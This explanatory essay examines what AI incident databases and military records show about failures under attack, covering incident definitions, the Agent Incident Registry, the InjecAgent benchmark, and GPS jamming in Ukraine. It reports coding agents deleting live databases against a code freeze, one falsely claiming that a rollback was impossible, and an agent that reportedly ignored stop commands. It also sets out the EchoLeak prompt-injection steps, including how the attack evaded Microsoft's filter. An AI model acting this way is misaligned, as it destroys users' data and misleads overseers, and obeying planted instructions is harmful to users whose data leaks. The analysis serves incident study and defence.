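# What AI incident data from adversarial deployments can and cannot teach about failure modes

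## What is an AI incident record, and what changes when someone wants the system to fail?

An AI incident record is a short written account of an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did, filed with the news reports, court papers or company statements that support it. Several organisations collect these records so that developers and regulators can learn how AI systems go wrong in use. They follow the example of aviation, which has pooled reports of accidents and close calls for decades. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* says that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and it partly credits these pooled reports.

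Aviation investigators can usually assume that nobody wanted the aircraft to crash, but people who study AI failures often can't make that kind of assumption. A drone may have to fly through radio jamming, and an email assistant reads whatever strangers send it. These are adversarial deployments, in which an opponent chooses inputs or conditions to make the system fail and changes them as the system changes. In a benign deployment, nobody is trying to make the system fail. Records from both are called "incidents", although they are evidence of different things. Two events from 2025 show the difference.

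In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit, an AI system that acts through tools, in this case by running commands on a computer. Lemkin had a code freeze in place, which prohibited any change to the live system. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's own posts, reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then generated messages stating incorrectly that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. No attacker was involved. The agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked", but a model's text about its own motives is weak evidence of why it acted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That remedy suggests that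 the agent's access permissions were part of the problem.

A month earlier the security start-up Aim Security had published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Aim's researchers had spent about three months reverse-engineering the product. They called their attack EchoLeak. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) sets out the steps:

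1. The attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary business document and contains hidden instructions for the AI.
2. The user later asks Copilot a question on a related subject, and Copilot's search component pulls the email into the text that the model reads.
3. The model follows the planted instructions, gathers internal data and writes it into the web address of an image.
4. The user's browser fetches the image automatically, and the address, with the data inside it, goes to the attacker.

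Aim reported the flaw in January and Microsoft fixed it in May. Microsoft said that no customer had been harmed and that it had no evidence of real-world exploitation. That statement deserves a little caution because it comes from the vendor and the attack was designed to leave the user no trace, but nobody has documented a victim.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) open *The Agent Incident Registry* with these same two cases. They count Replit as realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence, and EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability. They argue that grouping the two together hides a distinction that anyone designing safety tests needs.

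### Incident, hazard, vulnerability and near miss

The word "incident" is loose, partly by design. In aviation, an accident involves death or substantial damage, and an incident is an event that raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. AI usage has mostly dropped this distinction. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards institute NIST, recalled how the AI Incident Database chose its vocabulary. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" left out intentional harm, and "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" did not describe events. "Incident" was broad enough to cover both a crash and a fraud, so readers can't tell from the label alone which one happened.

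The two definitions that matter most in practice come from that database and from the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated and people, property or the environment suffered "alleged" harm or came close to it. The editors use "alleged" because they record public claims and do not rule on them. To decide whether a system is "implicated", they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, which can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of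 rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

The two organisations therefore classify near misses differently. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as a real example of a near miss. The database also has a separate term, "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Paeth and colleagues planned to align it with the OECD's "hazard", but the October 2026 guide still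 uses "issue".

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Harm followed (Replit) | Incident | Incident |
| An outside intervention prevented harm (the worker cuts the power) | Incident, as near harm | Hazard |
| Researchers showed that harm was possible (EchoLeak) | Issue; by default not an incident | Hazard |

Security specialists have a third vocabulary, which accounts for much of the confusion over EchoLeak. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that a threat could exploit or trigger, and an attack is a threat carried out. A security incident is any event that "actually or potentially" endangers the secrecy of a system's data, the accuracy of the system or its users' access to it. Because of the word "potentially", a successful demonstration counts as an incident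 even if it has no victim. A security engineer can therefore correctly call EchoLeak an incident, while an OECD analyst can correctly call it a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and adopted one that includes harm events and near misses.

An incident is a single event with a date and usually a victim, whereas a failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, described by its mechanism rather than its harm. "An agent with access to live data runs a destructive command that nobody asked for" is a failure mode, and the Replit incident is one instance of it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records another, from April 2026. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and destroyed a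 rental-management company's live data and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The company, model and coding tool were different from those in the Replit incident, but the mechanism was much the same. Incident records are useful for prevention largely because of repetitions like this one.

### The public collections

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors group the reports into incidents. For example, five articles about Replit support a single entry, *Incident 1152*. The database draws on whatever the press or researchers have made public.

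The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is faster and relies less on human reading. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write the summaries and labels. The results need checking. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classing the event as an incident, although Lemkin got the data back. It also attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", but nobody in the story misused anything in the ordinary sense.

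The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from the AI Incident Database and labels them by cause and type of risk. Its automated labels for the Replit incident list the AI as the cause, the harm as unintentional, and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness.

MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is organized around what attackers do, so a failure without an attacker has no natural place in it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, with countermeasures and illustrative case studies. Each technique has a label for the strength of its evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" as having worked in an exercise on a realistic system,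 and "realized" as having been used by a hostile actor in a real incident.

Kumar and colleagues published the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026. It is the newest and narrowest of the five, with 487 records, nearly all about AI agents and other autonomous systems. It is also the most useful here, because each record shows separately whether the AI acted or was the target, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered harm. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they declare.

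### Four situations

The lessons of an incident depend on who, if anyone, was trying to cause the failure. An outsider may attack the system, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot in a staged attack. Or a user who wants to cause harm may misuse the system, which then does what that user wants. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used an AI agent to orchestrate the operation.

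A system may also fail unprompted, as Replit's agent did. This is a no-adversary failure, one with no trigger from an attacker.

A system can also fail in a hostile setting without any interference from an opponent. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery was on alert for missiles because of the war, and its crew had very little time to question the classification, but no Iraqi signal had deceived the system. Patriot is older than most of what people now call AI, but the same pattern applies to newer systems.

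Existing schemes handle this last case badly. Atherton and McGregor offer editors three lenses (misuse, failure and security), and a Patriot-type event would go under "failure", alongside a chatbot that invents a legal citation. The Agent Incident Registry would class it with the Replit case as a safety failure, a category Kumar and colleagues reserve for events without an adversary. Both placements are defensible, but neither records that the surroundings were hostile.

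The other distinctions are not sharp either. McGregor points out that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, because a user who gets the model to fulfil a request the provider set it to refuse has defeated a defence. The espionage campaign could therefore count as misuse of the agent and, if the attackers had to trick it past its refusals, also as an attack on it.

### What an opponent does that the weather does not

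Four methods of attack account for most of the evidence from hostile settings, including jamming, spoofing and decoys. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, which can make a drone lose its satellite position or its link to the pilot. In spoofing, the attacker transmits a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, so the equipment keeps working but calculates the wrong position. A decoy is an object built to resemble a target, such as an inflatable tank. The camera may record it accurately, but the system misidentifies it.

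Prompt injection is the equivalent for systems that read. An attacker plants text in material that a model will process, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a web page, an email or a file. It works because current models receive instructions and the material they process through the same channel. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss described the problem to Goldman: "Imagine a person that does everything he reads." Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, counted a dozen products on which similar attacks had already worked. He traced these attacks to systems that combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way of sending data out.

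All four methods could, in principle, have accidental equivalents. Solar storms disturb satellite signals, and a web page can contain an instruction that its author never meant for a machine. But an opponent also adapts, looking at the defence and choosing the next input accordingly. Rain can blind a car's camera, but where it falls doesn't depend on where the camera is weakest, and it doesn't change after the manufacturer improves the lens. Other drivers do react to a self-driving car, though very few of them are trying to make it crash.

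In EchoLeak, the researchers adapted their attack to Microsoft's defenses. Microsoft had a filter to catch planted instructions, so the researchers worded their email as if it were addressed to a human reader, and the filter let it through. Microsoft also blocked most outside web addresses, so the researchers routed the stolen data through Teams and SharePoint addresses, which Copilot's security policy allowed. MITRE ATLAS (2026) treats this kind of tailoring as a separate stage of attack, in which adversaries use what they know about the target to prepare inputs for it.

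An adversary changes what a single record can show. The Replit deletion came out of ordinary use, and the conditions behind it will recur about as often as people give agents similar tasks and permissions. The EchoLeak email came from a three-month search for something that would work. It proves that Copilot could be made to leak data, but not how often it would do so if nobody were trying. Adversaries also have a reason to look for ways around a repair, whereas no one had a reason to look for another route to Replit's live data once the company had separated its databases. Microsoft attempted a fix for EchoLeak in April 2025 and found further problems around the flaw in May. A year after the fix, the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) recorded that the security company Varonis had found a different way to extract emails and authentication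 codes from the same assistant, this time through crafted links.

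## How do records from hostile settings differ from ordinary incident databases?

Ordinary incident databases mostly collect harms that journalists noticed. Records from hostile settings come largely from people whose job is to attack systems, and many of these records describe no harm. Armed forces also keep accident records, but the US Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) exempts losses to enemy action.

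An entry in any of the four collections below can exist even though the AI did what its user wanted.

| Collection | Who chose the inputs | Who writes the record | What earns an entry | An entry without an AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Usually ordinary users, or someone misusing the AI | Editors, from press reports | Alleged harm or near harm | A scammer clones a voice |
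| OECD monitor | Anyone; the labels don't separate attackers from users | Language models, from news stories | Actual harm, or plausible future harm | A drone hits its target |
| Agent Incident Registry | An attacker or researcher in most records | Staff of a security vendor, from published sources | A disclosed event involving an AI agent or other autonomous system | A criminal uses an agent to break into a company |
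| US military mishap records | Nobody hostile, by rule | The military's own investigators | Unintended injury or damage | A crew error wrecks a working aircraft |

### Malicious actors in the general databases

The general databases include many hostile people, but few of them are attacking an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, under "malicious actors". These are the project's latest published percentages. The repository's current page still ranks malicious actors first but gives no share.

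Of the 426 incidents behind the 35%, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her parents is misusing a voice generator that works as designed. Such entries are good evidence of what criminals do with AI, but they contain almost nothing about how AI fails under attack.

The same taxonomy puts attacks on AI systems under "privacy and security". In an older set of labels for the AI Incident Database, 76 of 988 incidents (about 8%) fall under that heading, and some of those are privacy leaks with no attacker.

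Recent additions follow a similar pattern. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. They included 27 scams and impersonations and 25 political influence operations, compared with 11 cases involving agents and cybersecurity. Even those 11 mix attacks with other failures. In one, someone hid a prompt injection in a Brazilian labour-court petition, and in another, a message in Morse code reportedly induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The group also includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, apparently with no attacker involved.

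The MIT shares are approximate because a language model assigns the labels. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports checking the labels against two expert reviewers on only 10 incidents, so changing one label could move an agreement score by ten percentage points.

A category's share of incidents can fall even when its number of incidents rises, because shares must add up to 100%. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. A large increase in scam reports could produce that fall, so it doesn't show that AI systems became more robust. Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton's batch includes a large cluster from Kosovo because Atherton looked for older local cases that had received little attention abroad.

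### Journalists, attackers and companies as authors

Press reports tend to explain who got hurt better than what the system did. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and accepted earlier criticism that media reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. Developers and deployers could supply that detail, but only 5.8% of new incidents have had an official response since the database's editors began collecting responses in 2023. They describe one informative exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators investigated and published reports, which a later study used to identify 24 sources of risk.

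Some of the most useful evidence about AI agents is private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that public data excludes an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a task. Companies hold this material and may come under pressure to preserve it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reported in August 2026 that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, had proposed a framework for reporting incidents. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong.

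Security researchers know which input caused a failure because they chose it, and they often publish the steps. An engineer can learn more about how a failure happened from Aim's account of EchoLeak than from the press coverage of the Replit deletion. But researchers' accounts mostly describe attacks that worked, and as Kumar and colleagues note, reports seldom cover controls that stopped an attack.

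### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry puts both sorts of record into one scheme, so it is the best place to see the effect of combining them. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records that cover disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Every record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation supporting the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked a retrievable source.

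A quotation shows that somebody made a claim, but the claim may still be false. The labels are also hard to assess. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed.

The unit of counting also matters. A malware campaign with thousands of victims is one record, and so is a flaw that a researcher demonstrated once on a test account. The results by route of disclosure are very lopsided:

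| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack, attempt or misuse) | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure (no adversary supplied the trigger) | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure (a reported vulnerability or threat) | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| **All records** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

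The 38% depends on how many records come from each route. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the project's own site, states that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." If researchers had reported twice as many vulnerabilities, with the same 1% leading to harm, the overall share would fall to 27%, even though no agent had become safer. If the registry left out disclosures and demonstrations, the share would be 89%. Estimating the risk of deploying an agent would require the number of times people ran such agents, including uneventful runs, which the registry does not have.

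The link between route and harm partly reflects how failures get reported. A researcher who reports a flaw before anyone exploits it will almost always produce a record without a victim. There are unusual exceptions, such as a research demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. A failure without an attacker usually becomes news because somebody lost something. The 95% is therefore no reason to think that spontaneous failures are more dangerous than attacks.

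Kumar and colleagues also had to decide whether the agent itself had acted in each event, or whether the AI was only the target, a person had acted on its output, or someone had merely elicited a response from it. They judged that the agent acted in 380 records, of which 124 (33%) involved realized harm. But they marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records. If every debatable record without harm counts as the agent's action and every debatable record with harm does not, the share with harm drops to 27%. The opposite choice raises it to 42%. This range comes from disagreement over who did what, so it would remain even if the registry contained every public disclosure.

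One prolific publisher can change the results about as much. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the 336. Excluding its records raises the share involving realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

#### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

In those 336 registry records, the share with realized harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for consequential steps, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These records can't establish whether autonomy caused the difference.

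The route of disclosure confounds the relationship between autonomy and harm, because it varies with autonomy and is itself strongly connected to harm. Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a flaw and hurt nobody, while fully autonomous systems more often entered the registry through attacks in the wild or safety failures.

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
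|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with realized harm | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Records from disclosures or demonstrations | 76 of 83 (92%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 117 of 169 (69%) | 26 of 59 (44%) |
| Share with harm after reweighting (all 487 records) | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

For the last row, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share after giving every autonomy group the same mix of disclosure routes, and most of the gradient disappeared. The reweighted figures are unreliable because some of the groups behind them contain only one or two records, and they don't show that autonomy is harmless. Testing whether it is would require comparing similar systems that do similar work with different amounts of autonomy.

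#### The comparison with InjecAgent

The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues that measures how agents respond to indirect prompt injection. The benchmark combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 test cases. In each one, the tool's response contains an attacker's instruction.

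An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a production database unprompted, because no case tests for that. The registry's 92 safety failures include destructive commands, posts that nobody told the agent to publish, and control failures in physical machines. The agent itself acted in 82 of them, and 77 of those caused actual harm.

InjecAgent also covers few of the settings where agents work. Kumar and colleagues mapped its cases onto three of the registry's twelve "surfaces", or kinds of system, with 434 cases for enterprise assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. The mapping involves some judgment, because the benchmark runs every case in one generic test framework.

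InjecAgent does what its name suggests, so these limits are not a defect. But it would be a mistake to treat a good score on it as evidence of general safety. To cover the gap, Kumar and colleagues recommend tests that contain no hostile text and vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery.

Incident records lack some of the details that such tests need. The sources behind 390 of the 487 records don't report whether a control worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

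#### Commercial interest

Kumar and colleagues work for the software firm Anaconda, which announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security firm whose site hosts the registry (Anaconda, 2026). A long public list of agent failures is good for Enkrypt AI's business. Kumar and colleagues say this conflict of interest bears on their decisions about what to collect and how to label it. They plan a corrections process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze the data.

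They mainly conclude that readers should not use the counts to measure risk or rank vendors, which doesn't read like a sales pitch. The choice of what to include deserves more suspicion than the arithmetic, because outsiders can check the arithmetic from the published tables.

### Harm without failure

In the Replit case, the system failed and someone suffered for it. In war, failure and harm are less tightly linked, and one often occurs without the other, though people who read incident databases easily come to expect them together.

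The OECD monitor classes some events as AI incidents even though the weapons involved worked as their operators intended. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* describes trials of drones that find and strike moving ground targets, in which six of the seven companies' systems passed. The monitor classes the event as an AI incident, with the machine-written explanation that "the AI system itself is the source of harm". OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* applies the same label to a test near Bakhmut in which autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers.

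This is consistent with the OECD's definition, which covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction, and so includes a soldier's death. But the entries can't be used as a list of failures unless someone checks what each system was supposed to do.

OECD's *Ukraine Deploys Autonomous AI-Guided FPV Drones in Combat Despite Jamming* covers small attack drones that can lock onto a target and strike it after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. At least six of the news stories grouped under this entry are labeled "AI incident" because the drones hit something. Another story in the group, about American drones that glitched and got lost in Ukraine, has the same label. Anyone counting incidents would give the same weight to a drone that reached its target despite jamming and one that got lost.

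The entry as a whole has yet another label, "AI hazard". The stated reason is that no harm had occurred, although the entry's summary mentions destroyed enemy assets. This explanation is identical to the one for a single KyivPost article about the development of the guidance system, so the monitor seems to have applied that article's label to the whole group. OECD's *Shield AI's V-BAT drones empower Ukraine’s frontline operations* also groups dissimilar stories. It is labelled an "incident" because jam-resistant drones helped to strike Russian forces, but it includes stories about Japan buying the same aircraft and about crashes of Amazon's delivery drones.

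The monitor can also leave out failures that cause no harm. If jamming sends an attack drone into an empty field, the drone has failed its operator but may have spared several lives, and the monitor could easily have no entry for it. If an army fixed this weakness, the monitor would record more incidents, because more drones would reach their targets.

### How military rules split the data

Military safety offices separate accidents from intended harm by definition. The Department of Defense instruction defines a mishap as an unplanned event that causes injury, illness or damage. Staff first ask whether anyone intended the outcome. If someone did, the event is not a mishap, so a successful drone strike never enters the safety record.

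Staff then check the event against 21 exemptions. One covers damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy", and another covers sabotage and terrorism. If either applies, staff stop the mishap procedure but still do the usual workplace reporting when personnel are hurt. The instruction is still in use. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, lists it as verified in May 2026.

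The rules deliberately make an exception for friendly fire and require both a legal and a safety investigation, so an event like the Patriot battery shooting down the British Tornado would enter the safety record. If the same battery missed an incoming enemy missile and was destroyed by it, the loss would be exempt. The same software could make a classification error in both events.

Electronic attack is harder to classify. Suppose a surveillance drone loses its satellite signal and crashes. If a transmitter on its own base caused the interference, the crash is a mishap. If an enemy jammer caused it, the crash is presumably "direct action of an enemy", although the exemption doesn't mention jamming. The drone's navigation software may have had the same weakness in both cases, but an analyst with only the safety records would see only the first crash. Somebody would also have had to decide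 the cause of each crash before filing it.

The exemption also covers manoeuvres in response to "a perceived hostile threat". On a plain reading, this would exempt the loss of an aircraft that crashed while responding to a false missile alarm from its own warning system, even though the equipment was at fault and no enemy was involved.

Many of the remaining drones are too cheap to qualify. If nobody is hurt, the instruction requires a safety investigation only when damage reaches $50,000. The loss of an aircraft normally counts as the most serious class of mishap whatever its value, but that rule excludes drones of up to 1,320 pounds. A cheap attack drone can therefore fly into a hillside because of a software fault without requiring a safety investigation, even when no enemy is nearby.

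Exempt losses may still be recorded. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3750.6R* (2009) had a separate form for them, the "Direct Enemy Action Mishap Report". U.S. Air Force rules, however, allow an investigator to request the deletion of a safety record when an exemption applies, provided that the investigator uploads supporting documents. For the two most serious classes of mishap, safety staff must review the evidence before they approve the request. A crash can therefore be filed with ordinary accidents and then removed once investigators blame the enemy. A failure rate calculated from that file would be of little use for estimating how the same aircraft performs under attack.

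## What does the record show about jamming, spoofing and decoys?

Because military safety offices exclude losses to enemy action, the public evidence on jammed and deceived weapons comes mainly from leaked assessments, expert testimony, combat footage and satellite photographs. The best numbers are for conventional guidance, which follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. For weapons that use machine learning, the public record consists mostly of anecdotes and manufacturers' claims.

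### Jamming satellite-guided weapons

A satellite-guided bomb calculates its position from GPS signals, compares it with the target's coordinates and adjusts its fins. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. A jammed bomb falls back on inertial guidance, which estimates position from the bomb's own acceleration and rotation, and small errors add up until impact. The JDAM is an American kit that adds satellite guidance to an unguided bomb. *Jamming JDAM* (2023), from the London defence institute RUSI, describes jamming as a threat to accuracy that does not stop the weapon working.

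The usual example of the damage is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. In 2024 The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command had prepared between autumn 2023 and April 2024. They showed that the share of Excalibur shells hitting their targets fell from more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over the next several months. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a US House subcommittee of a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, credited the figures to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI.

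Accuracy probably did collapse, as both accounts report. They differ on the starting point and the speed, and neither gives the number of shells fired. The Ukrainian analysts relied on direct visual observation and warned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period, many of them unobserved. If crews by then were firing Excalibur mainly where jamming was heavy, the late figure would understate how well the shell worked elsewhere.

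GPS jamming may not explain the whole decline. Guided 155mm shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and some of them don't use GPS. The Post found no explanation. Russian units may have hidden or moved their equipment more, which would lower the hit rate of any shell.

Everyone who supplied these numbers had an interest in publicizing them. Ukrainian officials told the Post they hoped to draw attention to their military's needs. Patt was arguing that the Pentagon should update software faster, and a shell that loses nearly all its effectiveness in six weeks supports his case well. That doesn't make the numbers false, since an army asking for better weapons also needs to know which ones fail. But it would be a mistake to quote 6% as a property of the shell.

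The Post's documents and interviews covered several other weapons, all with conventional guidance:

| Weapon | Reported performance | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Over 50% on target in early 2023, under 10% some months later | Ukraine abandoned it and the US stopped deliveries |
| JDAM bomb | Misses of 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile within weeks of its introduction in February 2023 | Improved guidance arrived in May, Russia added countermeasures, and hit rates reached a low in July |
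| GBU-39 bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% struck their targets | Still working when the assessments ended |
| GLSDB, the GBU-39 adapted for ground launch | "Ineffective", with no rate given | The US took it back for adjustments |

The JDAM row is the most useful because it follows one weapon through a failure, a repair and a second failure. The bomb's hit rate was still above 60% for much of the year. Data from only March or only July would have made it look nearly useless, while the annual figure alone would have hidden the attacks on it. Even these figures come from leaks. RUSI noted that exact information on the extended-range JDAM's effectiveness in Ukraine had not become public, and that a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised its accuracy a month before leaked American documents revealed worries about jamming.

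The figure of nearly 90% for the GBU-39 reflects about five months of exposure to Russian jammers at most, because Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that worked at the time to become much less effective within a year. The ground-launched version, the GLSDB, uses essentially the same bomb but did badly, so resistance to jamming can't be the only thing that mattered. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed "multiple reasons", including jamming, tactics and logistics, for the failure of a weapon that other experts identified as the GLSDB. *US resumes supply of modernised high-precision guided GLSDB bombs to Ukraine* (Diakonov, 2025) cited Reuters' sources as saying that an upgraded version could return to the battlefield within days.

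One senior official told the Post that jamming had made the rockets fired from HIMARS launchers "completely ineffective", while the newspaper also reported that Kyiv still considered them effective. The same error can count as a failure or not, depending on the target. Jamming could push a rocket 50 feet or more off course, which may still be close enough to damage an ammunition depot but would make it miss a pontoon bridge.

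#### Russia's glide bombs

Russia had the same problem and partly solved it. Its glide bombs are old high-explosive bombs with wings and a satellite receiver attached. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of a Forbes article, describes Ukrainian jammers making them miss by wide margins. Russian engineers responded with better antennas. An antenna with several elements can compare the signals arriving at each one and reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. More elements let it block more jammers at once. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) traces the progression from four elements to eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025, with a sixteen-element version now in mass production, according to Ukrainian military intelligence.

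It is hard to tell from outside whether this worked, because Russia does not publish its targets. Drozdova (2026) found a way to estimate it from craters in satellite images in *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, an investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Texty. Bombs that miss at random should land in open fields roughly in proportion to the area those fields cover, while bombs that hit their targets should land more often among buildings, trees and roads, where soldiers shelter.

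Near Selidovo in June 2025, Texty's researchers counted 704 craters, of which 285 lay outside fields. About 218 would be expected there by chance, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3. On a section of the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5. The researchers attribute the improvement to the new antennas.

This measurement doesn't depend on either army's reports, but the two places are not directly comparable. If chance would put 218 of 704 craters near Selidovo outside the fields, then about 31% of the area was non-field land, and the ratio there could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. A ratio of 3.5 is possible only where non-field land makes up less than about 29% of the area. Some of the difference between the two fronts could therefore come from the landscape, or from where the soldiers were.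 The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the intended coordinates.

The trend within the Huliaipole section is free of most of this difficulty. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, and the researchers suggest that Ukrainian jamming was catching up.

Aris (2026), in *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*, gives a much worse assessment of the same weapon in the same summer, and counts 8,385 launched in July. Both assessments can be true, because a bomb can be much more accurate than it was in 2025 and still miss by a lot, and the crater ratio doesn't measure how far bombs miss. Радіо Свобода's *Розвідка Британії пояснила, чому авіабомби, якими РФ атакує Україну, падають у Росії* cites the independent Russian outlet Astra, which counted 25 glide bombs dropped on Russia or Russian-occupied territory in 2026. The count doesn't show whether jammed receivers, faulty kits or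 aircrew mistakes were responsible.

### What jamming did to drones

Both armies gave their drones machine vision, which relies on machine learning, to cope with jammed radio links. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, the drone's software stores an image of it, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch.

The best-known failure involves the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes combat footage published in January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The video shows that the drone hit the wrong object, but not why. The software may have lost the vehicle against a cluttered background, or a fault elsewhere in the drone may have pulled it off course. At the time, Western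 experts were questioning how automated the Lancet was. The clip also shows only one of an unknown number of flights.

Reports from 2025 come from the people who flew and built these systems, and most are unenthusiastic. Stepanenko recounts that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told reporters it was still "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. On the small quadcopters used at the front, it had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres.

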